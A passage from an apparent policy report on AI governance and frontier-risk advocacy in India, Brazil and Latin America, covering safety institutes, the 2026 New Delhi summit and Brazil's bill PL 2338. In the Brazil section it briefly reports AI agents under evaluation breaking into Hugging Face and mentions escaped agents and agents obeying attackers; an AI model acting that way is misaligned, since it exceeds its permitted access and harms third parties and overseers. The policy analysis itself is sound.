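The Centre also objected that an incident database records harm after the fact, and wanted risk assessments before deployment. A frontier-risk group would raise the same objection, although the Centre's example was a person who loses health insurance because of a biased system. The committee kept the database largely unchanged. It included the audits the Centre had asked for, but as one voluntary option among several. It also supported a copyright exception that would let developers train models on protected works, roughly as the Centre had suggested. The Centre's letter probably wasn't the reason, since AI companies benefit from such an exception and several other countries already have one.

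Access Now asked for mandatory transparency from government bodies that use AI. The committee instead recommended that industry publish transparency reports voluntarily. Access Now also urged the ministry not to require encrypted platforms to trace messages, because they would have to weaken everyone's privacy to do so. The committee says that tracing tools could be useful and that their limits, including risks to privacy, need examination. This is at most a partial success for Access Now, because it doesn't exempt encrypted platforms. The committee responded to a request for environmental impact assessments with a general statement that AI development should be environmentally responsible.

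The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group in Delhi, published its submission in March 2025. Mohanty cites the group among critics who doubt that voluntary promises will change companies' behaviour and want binding rules as well, but the committee chose the voluntary approach.

These three organisations reached step two on the scale, and Access Now also had contact with the ministry through the roundtable. None has a clear case for step five. Some of their points may have had an effect that nobody can now trace, because the guidelines do not link any change to a particular submission. But the committee took whole lists from Mohanty's papers, while the commenters' most specific requests, such as the cap on industry seats, are not in the final text.

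*AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), from the digital-rights group Center for the Study of Organized Hate, criticises the "dominance of the speculative existential risk narrative in AI safety" after the first two AI summits. Whether or not that criticism holds internationally, it does not fit the Indian guidelines, which give far more space to deepfakes than to loss of control and do not list superintelligence among the risks.

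### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Carnegie India's writers made a commercial case for an Indian safety institute in 2024, and Mohanty and Sahu gave a practical one. Their interviewees doubted that the government had the technical expertise to enforce new AI rules, and Mohanty and Sahu argued that an institute could supply it through research, testing, training and cooperation with other countries. They reported that some experts wanted the government to settle the institute's scope and structure carefully before setting it up.

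The government announced the institute at the end of January 2025, less than four months after the roundtable. It is unclear whether Carnegie's November paper influenced the decision, because Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore already had such bodies and the ministry had started its own consultation before the paper came out.

The institute follows a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office sets priorities and coordinates while universities and other partners do most of the research. Britain instead built a central institute with its own testing staff. India's model suits a country with strong engineering schools and a shortage of specialists in government. It is cheaper, it can start quickly, and a laboratory in Chennai can work on Tamil while one in Guwahati works on Assamese.

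The drawback is that the partners' interests largely determine what gets done. The government's announcement mentioned eight projects already under way, and the guidelines describe the continuing technical work as bias mitigation, privacy tools, explainable AI and machine unlearning (making a model forget something it has learned). To test whether a new American model could break into a bank, the hub would need a partner with skilled hackers, a secure laboratory and access to the model with its safeguards off. Bias researchers have no reason to maintain any of these. If the hub wanted to address frontier risk, it would have to fund at least one partner specifically to run such tests.

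The drafting committee wants the institute to test AI systems, analyse emerging risks, draft standards, train officials and promote safety tools. Its forecasting work would cover online safety, privacy, data governance, jobs and competition. The committee did not give it the power to demand access to a model or delay a release. This matches advice Mohanty had passed on, that the institute should begin with research and testing and leave enforcement to others. The committee also wants the institute to represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes, which India has not joined.

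How much this matters would depend on two other bodies. The AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy across government, with members from ministries, regulators and official advisory bodies. The Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on subjects including "new and emerging capabilities of AI" and potential risks. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from mid-February, still listed creating both bodies among the short-term tasks and recommended adequate resources for the safety institute. It also restored loss of control to its list of risks.

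The expert committee is the most promising of the new bodies for a frontier-risk group. Its members would have to explain new AI capabilities to the officials who set policy, and a researcher who had tested frontier models for cyber or biological misuse would be well qualified to do that. But judging by the drafting committee, the ministry picks people it already knows from universities, law firms, industry and its own programmes. A young organisation in Delhi or Chennai would probably do better to work with a centre such as CeRAI, and have its findings ready when work on the next draft begins, than to add one more submission to the 2,500 already made.

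## India: frontier-risk groups at the 2026 AI Impact Summit

About 600,000 people attended the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection. The summit brought the officials who run India's AI policy together with delegations from more than 100 countries for a week. India's frontier-risk groups seem to have spent that week mostly meeting one another and foreign researchers. The official work on safety went to people the IT ministry already knew, above all Balaraman Ravindran, who had chaired the committee behind the national AI governance guidelines.

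### Local groups and visitors

The Secure AI Futures Lab (SAFL) is a young organisation in Delhi. In a December 2025 job advertisement, SAFL described itself as a hub for expertise on developing advanced AI safely in India and South Asia. It planned workshops, campus events, grants and "curated dinners", and wanted to anchor India's contribution to the global safety debate during and after the summit. The new employee would work closely with the leaders of SAFL and Impact Academy and manage relationships with senior academics, think tanks and government-linked institutions.

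*Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes how Impact Academy's fellowships place technical people from around the world with AI safety organisations. Impact Academy had already worked in India in 2024, when it incubated Axiom Futures, which ran a two-month research fellowship and an online careers course for Indians who wanted to work on AI safety. SAFL's link to Impact Academy is the main reason to count it as a frontier-risk group. SAFL's own advertisement mostly uses the phrase "trustworthy AI", which could equally describe the work of a laboratory that studies biased loan decisions.

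The rest of the Indian community is mostly volunteers. They have reading groups in Bangalore and have held events in Hyderabad and Delhi. Two weeks before the summit, three of them organised an online meeting for people working on AI safety in India to compare plans. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* had 107 registrations, and a WhatsApp group for the summit grew to around 180 members. Even so, two of the volunteers found that many people in the field didn't know about each other and had no obvious place to meet.

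AI Safety Connect, AI Safety Asia and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative work in several countries, including India. Oxford's group had the best access to officials of any frontier-risk organisation in Delhi. In November 2025 it held a closed-door meeting there with Carnegie India and the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation. The IT ministry made the meeting an official pre-summit event. Attendees included Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, and Abhishek Singh, who heads the IndiaAI Mission (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Two members of the Oxford group also met both men separately.

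No Indian frontier-risk group is known to have had meetings at that level. Oxford brought a famous computer scientist, Stuart Russell, and a former adviser to a British prime minister, and its Indian partners already knew the officials. A new group in Delhi could more easily find partners who know officials than bring guests this prominent.

### Three rooms in February

The Secure AI Futures Lab (SAFL) did get a room at the summit's main venue for its *Hardware-Rooted AI Sovereignty Workshop*. The workshop's stated aim was to align AI infrastructure with India's strategic priorities and the goals of the IndiaAI Mission, and its public description did not mention severe risks. The subject may still have been a sensible choice. Whoever controls the chips can in principle monitor or limit what runs on them, so an IndiaAI official who attended out of interest in sovereignty could also hear about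 safety.

Two of the volunteers attended the main summit, AI Safety Connect's event and a mixer they had helped organise. They said they were new to policy, and they saw only a few of the summit's several hundred sessions, mostly on governance. They liked that admission was free and open to everyone. In the sessions they attended, they heard speakers discuss job losses, bias and who owns computing power, but not gradual disempowerment or AI concentrating economic power in a few hands. Panellists spoke vaguely and often left questions unanswered. In private, some of the same people were much more candid about uncertainty and serious risks.

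The volunteers didn't name these panellists or repeat what they said, so this is weak evidence about what any particular official believes. It does suggest that a frontier-risk group would achieve more by talking to panellists privately than by asking them questions from the audience.

The summit had a formal track on safety, although the volunteers thought it did not. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a post on an Indian government website, describes the track's closing session, which was for policymakers and covered international coordination on AI safety. Ministers took part. The volunteers may have missed the track because the summit's website had no useful way to search or filter the programme, and members of the community had to build their own tools to find sessions.

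AI Safety Connect held a much smaller event with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. About 250 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society attended the main day on 18 February, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation risks* quotes a statement that in the race to build more powerful AI "safety is clearly not the priority".

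The volunteers found this event better than the main summit. They could walk up to Russell after his talk, and they heard SaferAI, a research group, present numerical estimates of the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They were less impressed by a workshop on "red lines", uses or abilities of AI that governments should forbid. Nearly everyone there agreed, the proposed lines were very basic (AI must not be allowed to kill people, for instance), and nobody explained how to enforce them. Some policymakers who spoke about risk couldn't point to any evidence when the volunteers asked for it. An IT ministry official who asked the same thing would have left with a poor impression of the subject.

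AI Safety Connect also held a closed-door briefing during the summit, where its co-founder Nicolas Miailhe presented the week as a turning point for India and the Global South, according to CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit*.

The volunteers held and paid for their own mixer on 17 February. About 80 people registered and 30 to 40 came. Another 15 to 20 were on a waiting list because the venue was small. Introductions became chaotic, so the organisers set up tables by topic, including threat models, expected AI capabilities, and whether developers should pause. The mixer had the frankest discussion of frontier risk of the three events, but there is no record that it put the group in contact with government. Its organisers wanted to help officials prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a proposal on that subject would have been worth bringing to the main summit.

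### The Safe and Trusted AI working group

Seven official working groups prepared the summit's results. Ravindran chaired the one on Safe and Trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. He describes its work to Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), an interview whose transcript is AI-generated. The group's members were governments and international organisations, not companies. Ravindran says the three chairs never disagreed about the substance and shared the view that regulation should not hold back the use of AI.

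Outsiders could still take part in some of the preparation, including a public conclave the group held at IIT Madras in December 2025. The programme in CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* lists proposed speakers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also lists Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, the Indian research group on technology and society. Nobody is listed under SAFL's name. There were also two closed-door roundtables of about 20 people, but the programme does not name the participants.

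The group's first product is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared online library of benchmarks, testing tools and good practice for places with little money or data. For example, a state health department that wanted to check a chatbot in Odia could look for an existing test for a similar language. The library was called the "AI Safety Commons" at the December conclave, but by the summit its name no longer included "safety". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) also notes the change. The contents could stay the same, since a test of whether a model helps with hacking would fit under either name.

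The library had made modest progress by June. The organisers had joined the OECD, the UK AI Security Institute, Mozilla and others in asking developers to submit open-source testing tools by the end of March. Ravindran said that India would host the library, that his colleagues had begun to gather material, and that an announcement would come soon. But governments had not committed enough money for the Commons to develop its own tools, so it would start with existing ones. Anyone who wanted it to include tests for dangerous capabilities would therefore have to submit them. A group like SAFL could use the UK institute's free testing software to prepare some for India and submit them at little expense.

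In *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, Basu (2026) is sceptical of the whole approach. India has promoted similar libraries for digital public services and for cybersecurity, with fairly modest results so far. Basu argues that these libraries let India act as a leader of the Global South without taking a position that could offend Washington, Beijing or Moscow. He also warns that a library of "best" practices can hide the problems with those practices. An entry for a testing tool should at least explain what the tool fails to catch.

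The second product is a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It sets out issues that a national AI policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. Ravindran says almost none of the 22 would have supported a prescriptive text. The drafters borrowed from India's own guidelines, which discuss loss of control at some length. When Ravindran describes the note, he mentions regulation, capacity building and access to computing power, but not loss of control. If the note leaves it out, a government that follows the advice could write a complete policy without considering that risk.

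### The Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI

Ravindran also helped start an unofficial network of research and civil-society organisations, which launched on 20 February, the last afternoon of the summit's main sessions. The founders were his centre at IIT Madras, Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center on AI Governance (co-founder of the Cape Town hub), ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before, called it the Global South Research Network on AI Safety, but its name no longer included "safety" when it launched.

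Aneja announced five projects for the first year, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). They cover tests in more languages, a classification of harms to women, advice on government purchasing, evaluation methods (including for effects on jobs), and AI tools for health workers. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of why such work matters. If a pregnant woman in Malawi tells a health chatbot that her waters have broken, her words translate literally into English as "I have thrown away water", and the model may miss an emergency.

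A health ministry would understand this immediately, but none of the five projects is about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The purchasing advice for governments could cover these risks if it included asking suppliers for their dangerous-capability results along with their language scores.

The network has strong official support. Abhishek Singh said that he and his team had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier, and promised it "all necessary support" from the IndiaAI Mission. Aneja said that what seems to be the IndiaAI Safety Institute (the machine transcript garbles the name) would join the steering committee. But Ravindran worried that the network would compete for donors with several similar ones, including one in Africa, one in China and one at the UN. He had hoped it would represent the Global South in the international network of safety institutes, though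 he asked whether he could still call them safety institutes.

### Whether the summit sidelined safety

The critics' best evidence is the summit's official text. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in each summit's declaration and found 15 at Bletchley Park, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times. It has a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", which calls a better understanding of "potential security aspects" important. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, adds that the declaration never refers to frontier AI or its risks, although company leaders at the same summit were predicting human-level AI within years.

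The companies' promises also became milder. In Seoul they had agreed to define what level of risk was intolerable and not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. In New Delhi, 13 developers agreed to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems and to improve testing across languages and cultures. IAPS concedes that the Seoul promises had limited effect and that several companies never published the safety plans they had promised. Still, critics can criticize a company for breaking a promise about dangerous models only if it made one.

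Abhishek Singh had defended the change before the summit. He told Transformer that frontier safety remained "on the table" but that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley, and that "the worst has not come true". That was accurate in February, but by June Ravindran was saying that people had not expected new models to be able to find and exploit software flaws on their own.

Ravindran rejects the charge that the summit neglected safety. He says that more than 60 per cent of its events and discussions were about "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". The podcast's written summary changes this to "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", which leaves out access. The omission matters because access to AI was the summit's main theme, and a session on cheap computing power for universities would count towards his 60 per cent. The figure is also an estimate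 he made in conversation, and it doesn't show how many sessions dealt with severe risk. Globethics, which held a session at the summit, partly supports him in *Landmark Global South Summit calls for democratic AI governance* (2026), which found trust and safety among the most widely discussed themes.

He also argues that existential risk was the wrong place to start. In the Global South, AI could improve basic health care, schooling and government services, and he thinks it makes no sense to open that conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". The number is his own, perhaps chosen for effect, and people who work on frontier risk consider the danger far greater. His argument would be much less convincing to anyone who put the risk at one in a hundred rather than one in a million.

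He is probably right about persuasion, though. At the African groups' roundtable the same week, Kenya's technology envoy had dismissed rogue AI as science fiction, and a summit that opened with the subject might have lost many ministers' attention in the first hour. That is a reason to begin with clinics and schools, but it does not explain why the declaration does not address severe risk at all.

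Diplomacy better explains why the declaration has no clause on frontier risk. Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund supported the declaration. The United States, China, Russia, Kenya and Brazil signed, but South Africa and Argentina are not on the list. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, argued that international forums could create central oversight and stifle innovation in the name of safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock*. The United States had refused to sign in Paris, and a clause on frontier risk might have led it to refuse again. India got very broad support for a declaration that places almost no demands on the companies building frontier models. Some critics would prefer to discuss frontier risk in a smaller forum.

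Like the frontier-risk groups, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the series' original safety vision had become diluted, but they wanted a "people-centered alternative", which is different from a return to Bletchley.

On balance, the critics are right about frontier risk and Ravindran is right about safety in the broader sense. Summit participants gave plenty of attention to whether AI works properly for people who speak Tamil or Swahili. They also discussed severe risks, in a policymakers' track and at nearby events, but nothing from those discussions appears in the text that governments signed.

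Ravindran does not dismiss frontier risk. In June he worried that India depends on foreign models to find flaws in its software, and that openly available models were gaining similar abilities. He thought India should use its large market as leverage and negotiate with other governments over access. A frontier-risk group would do much better to raise these concerns with him than existential risk, which he named as one of the two most overused terms in the field.

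### Contacts that led to further work

Digital Futures Lab has the clearest working relationship with the government, and it began before the summit. In October 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, announced that the IndiaAI Mission had selected the lab and a partner, Karya, to study gender bias in AI models for farming. That counts as invited work, step three on the scale of access. The network's promise of support in February built on this existing relationship. However, the lab is not a frontier-risk group, and the project is unrelated to frontier risk.

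After the summit, in June, SAFL held a hackathon at IIT Delhi with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, for participants from Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. From August to October it ran a national competition to make AI agents safe for India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems through which people prove their identity, pay and receive public services. Secure AI Futures Lab's *India Agentic AI Security Hackathon* records 373 attendees for the Bengaluru event. The subject is well chosen because an AI agent that has access to a payment system and starts obeying an attacker is a problem for the finance ministry, even if its officials are unfamiliar with loss of control.

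Neither announcement names a ministry as a sponsor or partner. SAFL's documented access therefore reaches step one at most, through the policymakers it invited to its February workshop. The volunteers have not documented even that much. Oxford's group wrote that its November meetings had "paved the way for more structured collaborations" in India, but neither it nor AI Safety Connect is known to have gone on to start a joint project with a ministry.

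IndiaAI offers an official route for groups that want more. It has invited partners, including universities, start-ups, industry and government departments, to work with the IndiaAI Safety Institute. The round of projects that included Digital Futures Lab also had a category for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company and an engineering institute in Dharwad won that category with a tool for testing generative AI. SAFL already works with IIT Delhi and has just spent three months collecting ideas for securing AI agents, so a joint bid in the next such round would be a natural step.

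## Brazil: frontier risk in the AI bill and the proposal for a safety institute

Brazil's Congress is considering PL 2338, the most developed AI bill in Latin America, and some of its vocabulary is close to the language of frontier risk. The bill defines "systemic risk", sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and requires reporting of serious incidents. No Brazilian frontier-risk group is known to have asked for any of these provisions. Two think tanks have proposed a national AI safety institute, but the institute has no legal mandate or budget.

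### A bill waiting in the Chamber of Deputies

A committee of jurists worked on the draft for a year before Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023. A temporary Senate committee then revised it. The committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, wrote the reports and proposed each new version. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), an analysis for the digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, describes the committee's vote on 5 December 2024 as unanimous. Five days later the full Senate passed the bill by a symbolic vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Three senators spoke against it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*.

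The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). Six of the Chamber's standing committees had jurisdiction over it, so the Chamber's president created a special committee in April (Stones Law, *Brazil Senate advances discussions on bill to regulate AI use*).

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies ever since. In June 2026 the Chamber's current president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). He had a practical reason to wait, since the bill has to return to the Senate if the deputies change it. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was also still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*,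 2026). By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the deputies were still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

Most of the public debate on the bill has been about subjects other than frontier risk. Copyright has divided senators since 2024, and Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that a debate in August 2026 centred on how the bill should protect journalists and authors. CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, has asked the Chamber to leave enough time between Ribeiro's new text and the final vote for people to read it and respond. If the deputies agree, a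 frontier-risk group could use that time to propose amendments.

### What a foreign developer would have to do

Suppose an American company sells access to a frontier model, a reseller in São Paulo offers it to hospitals, and one hospital uses it to sort emergency calls. Under the bill, the company is the developer, the reseller is the distributor and the hospital is the party that applies the system. The bill lists sorting emergency calls as a high-risk use, so the parties would have to assess how the system affects people's fundamental rights, dividing the work according to their roles.

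That assessment would probably not reveal whether the same model could help a criminal break into the hospital's network. The provision on systemic risk might cover this. The translation by DataGuidance, a legal information service, defines systemic risk as "potential negative adverse effects" of general-purpose and generative AI "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". Under Article 30, the developer of such a system would have several duties, including providing technical documentation and instructions clear enough for distributors and users to understand how the system works.

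The definition could include frontier risk, because a biological attack would violate the right to life and the effects only have to be potential. But it gives a regulator no way to decide which models qualify. The EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. PL 2338 has no such threshold and no provision on loss of control. A developer could argue that its model has no significant impact on rights, and a regulator without testing staff would struggle to prove otherwise. One proposal, made in a July 2025 presentation to the Chamber's special committee (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), would define "adverse effect" to include unintended and unexpected consequences. This would make the wording clearer but still wouldn't give the regulator a measurable criterion.

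The duty to report serious incidents is easier to apply. In the original text, available in English as AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), it covers incidents that put lives at risk, interrupt critical infrastructure or seriously damage property or the environment. The authority could order the company to reverse or limit the effects. The duty is broader than India's proposed incident database because a risk to life is enough to require a report.

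The Senate kept the reporting duty, but the bill largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real conditions. The exemption matters because OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Brazilian company, the regulator could have argued that an attack on real systems counts as a test in real conditions, and OpenAI's lawyers could have replied that it was a laboratory evaluation that went wrong. Deputies could settle the question by adding one sentence that ends the exemption whenever a system under test affects anyone outside the laboratory.

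The bill also bans some AI systems, including autonomous weapons. Zanatta and Rielli give another example, an app that helps young people make harmful substances from household cleaning products. However, the part of the ban that applies to such an app covers only systems built for a harmful purpose, so it does not cover a general-purpose model that can help with chemical weapons but was not built to do so.

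The 2023 text allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, with a ceiling of 50 million reais per violation. A company that earned 1 billion reais in Brazil would therefore pay at most 20 million, which would have little effect on a frontier developer. The text also allowed the authority to suspend a system, a more serious threat because a company would be reluctant to lose access to a country of more than 200 million people.

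### How "systemic risk" entered the text

The table compares Pacheco's original bill with the version that came out of the Senate committee.

| Subject | May 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | A principle, without a definition | A defined term that decides which general-purpose models carry extra duties |
| Assessing a system's level of risk before release | Mandatory for every system | Optional |
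| Serious incidents | Duty to report | Duty to report |
| Enforcement | One authority, chosen by the government | Existing regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority (ANPD) |

The definition of systemic risk came late, in *Complementação de Voto*, a supplement to the rapporteur's report dated 28 November 2024. In it, Gomes describes systemic risk as a filter for additional duties on general-purpose AI, so the term helped to limit how many models would carry those duties. He presented the new version as more favourable to innovation and further from Europe's precautionary approach. He also cited a G20 declaration to argue that countries like Brazil should share in the benefits of AI and not only suffer its risks.

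In another *Complementação de Voto* in early December, Gomes rejected four amendments from senators who wanted to restrict the duties to high-risk systems. He reasoned that the filter already narrowed the duties. He credited Senator Alessandro Vieira with extending the duties to generative AI and with the requirement for clear documentation.

Another safeguard, Article 31, was removed from the bill that week. It had required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before releasing a system commercially. Senator Marcos Rogério proposed the deletion, which had been made by 5 December. The article covered rights, the environment and information and did not mention weapons or loss of control, but its general duty to look for harm before release would have been a good place to add them.

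The Senate had also made the preliminary risk assessment voluntary. CGI.br points out that a law contradicts itself if it bases duties on risk but lets companies decide whether to assess that risk. It wants the deputies to change "may" to "must" in Article 12 and give small firms a simpler procedure.

None of the additions meets the test for influence by a frontier-risk group. The test first requires a dated request, and no request is known from CEGIA or AI Safety Brazil, the two Brazilian groups closest to the subject. They had opportunities, since the Senate committee held twelve public hearings by early July 2024 and another in September. The 1 July hearing would have suited them particularly well because it covered how to assess and classify AI risks, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). The September hearing covered self-regulation and good practice, according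 to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024).

The most likely source of the term is the EU's AI Act, which also applies "systemic risk" to general-purpose models and had been in force for almost four months when Gomes introduced his definition. Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, finds that the European law noticeably shaped most AI bills in the region. The International Bar Association reaches a similar conclusion in an analysis summarised in Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation*, and warns that such rules could strain regulators with few resources. But Gomes replaced the European definition's focus on capabilities with one on fundamental rights, in keeping with a bill whose drafters had put rights first from the start.

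Data Privacy Brasil was one of the organisations involved that early. Its co-director, Bruno Bioni, contributed to the jurists' draft, which puts the organisation at step four on the scale of access, and its staff spoke at Senate hearings. The systemic-risk clause appeared almost two years after the jurists had finished, so this involvement does not show that Data Privacy Brasil was its source. The research institute ITS Rio reached step two with a technical note on an earlier version of the bill. In it, ITS Rio (2024) discusses competition among AI companies and argues that Brazil should go beyond the EU's rules for large online platforms.

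Industry had a more visible effect. Zanatta and Rielli write that Gomes removed protections against mass layoffs at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. They opposed the change, so they are not neutral, but they identify a specific request and a specific deletion. No one can show equally specific evidence of influence on the provisions closest to frontier risk.

### CEGIA and AI Safety Brazil

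CEGIA and AI Safety Brazil are both small. CEGIA tries to bring AI safety into Brazilian governance debates and to interest more people in the field. AI Safety Brazil covers risks from biased systems to catastrophes. Neither has a documented meeting with a legislator or a ministry, so neither can yet be placed on the scale of access.

Timing is part of the explanation. The oldest frontier-risk efforts in Latin America date from about 2022, and one of the best known, the Brazilian-founded Condor Camp, has since closed. When these efforts began, the jurists were already working on the bill, and Data Privacy Brasil had been following AI legislation for about two years. A new group would have had to learn Senate procedure and find allies while the main choices were being made.

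The Chamber could still restore the duty in Article 31, whose removal Data Privacy Brasil objected to. A frontier-risk group could join rights organisations in requesting this, and propose adding attacks on infrastructure and help with biological weapons to the list of risks that developers must look for. Deputies would then hear one proposal from organisations with different concerns, one of which has worked on the bill from the beginning. AI Safety Brazil's broad scope should make such an alliance easier, but the final request would need to keep the severe risks.

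If passed, the bill would create other openings. It would set up a committee of AI experts and scientists within the regulatory system and require regulators to study periodically whether the law needs updating. The ANPD would represent Brazil in international AI bodies, so it would be the obvious office to approach about joining the network of AI safety institutes.

### An institute for a country that buys its models

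CEBRI, a foreign-policy think tank in Rio de Janeiro, and ITS Rio have proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. It would do technical work and advise the government, but leave regulation to others. The design starts from the fact that Brazil adopts frontier models but does not build them.

Britain's institute tests some models before their release. Brazil has no frontier developer, so a Brazilian institute would usually encounter a model after other countries had started using it. Its most urgent question would be whether the model works safely in Portuguese and in Brazilian institutions.

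If a health ministry wanted to use a foreign model to answer patients' messages, an institute of this kind could check the model's medical advice in everyday Brazilian Portuguese. It could also test whether the model's safeguards still work when someone asks in slang for help attacking a hospital's network. The ministry would receive the results before signing the contract.

Brazil already has people who can do some of this work. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás helped build MiJaBench, which tests in Portuguese and English whether models refuse harmful requests aimed at different minority groups. They found that a model's refusal rate can change sharply when only the targeted group changes. With the right specialists, the same method could test safeguards against cyber or biological misuse.

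The word "opportunities" in the institute's name should help win support from a minister who has to deliver growth. But it could also lead the government to judge the institute by how many public services adopt AI, which would give its director little reason to publish test results that would delay a popular project. The founders could reduce this problem by reserving part of the budget for severe risks and letting the institute publish its findings without a ministry's approval.

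The proposed safety institute has no budget yet. The proposal has no basis in law, and the government is not known to have adopted it or found a host for the institute. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Brazil reportedly announced its own safety institute focused on environmental applications, but that institute is not operating either. An environmental focus would suit Brazil's diplomacy, but a laboratory that checks AI tools for monitoring forests would not necessarily have the expertise to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

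No Latin American government runs an AI safety institute. Brazilian officials take part in international work on AI safety, including when Brazil co-chaired the New Delhi working group, but they have no national laboratory to supply them with evidence.

### Whether the bill should create the institute

PL 2338 could have given Brazil a safety institute with a mandate and stable funding. The strongest reason for one is the systemic-risk clause, because somebody has to decide whether a particular model poses systemic risk, and the ANPD's expertise is in personal data. A regulator that receives a report of an escaped AI agent must also be able to tell whether the developer's account is plausible. An institute founded by law would also be harder to abolish. Levy Daniel warns that new governments in the region often abandon their predecessors' policies, and Brazil has just held a general election.

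There are good reasons to keep the institute out of the bill, though. The bill has spent more than a year and a half in the Chamber, and adding an institute would give the deputies another budget and set of appointments to argue about. Researchers could start testing models now without waiting for the deputies. Companies may also share more with a technical body that cannot fine them. And Brazil's constitution allows only the president to propose laws that create federal public bodies, so a court might strike down an institute that members of Congress added. A separate bill on the governance of AI regulation, PL 6.237/2025, already deals with institutional arrangements and would be a more natural place for the institute.

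Levy Daniel suggests another option, regional institutes that several countries would support together. This could spread the cost of specialists, but Brazil and Argentina would first have to agree on what the institute was for, since Brazil has favoured regulation while Argentina has tried to attract investors by avoiding it.

On balance, the government would do better to start a small institute separately from PL 2338, perhaps inside an existing public research body, and use the bill to make it effective. The deputies could require developers of models with systemic risk to give their safety evaluation results to the ANPD, and allow the ANPD to ask an outside technical body to check them. That body could be the institute that CEBRI and ITS Rio proposed, or a university laboratory if the government does not found the institute.

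## Spanish-speaking Latin America: a policy observatory and student-based groups

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG, Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks) aims to influence governments. Its work with Argentina's disaster planners concerned food supplies after a nuclear war rather than AI, and its best claim to influence over AI rules is in the European Union. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), whose purpose is to train researchers, has no known contact with Argentina's government or Congress. Chile, Peru, Colombia and Mexico have produced AI laws or bills that appear to contain almost nothing on risks from frontier AI.

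### ORCG's route to governments

ORCG started in February 2023 and calls itself a science-diplomacy organisation, meaning it writes policy proposals for officials and connects them with experts. It covers Spain, Brazil and the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, a total of 20 countries with about 680 million people.

ORCG has published a theory of change, an account of how its work should lead to results. ORCG first brings a risk to an institution's attention, then explains it to the officials involved, many of whom have never come across the idea of a global catastrophic risk. After the government writes the risk into a law or national plan, ORCG checks that officials carry out the plan and encourages other countries to copy it. Checking that a plan is carried out is easy to neglect, as Kenya's unfunded AI strategy shows.

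ORCG argues that this work needs a regional specialist. Generic advice can backfire in a country whose institutions the adviser doesn't understand, and officials pay more attention to people they already trust.

### AI alongside pandemics and nuclear winter

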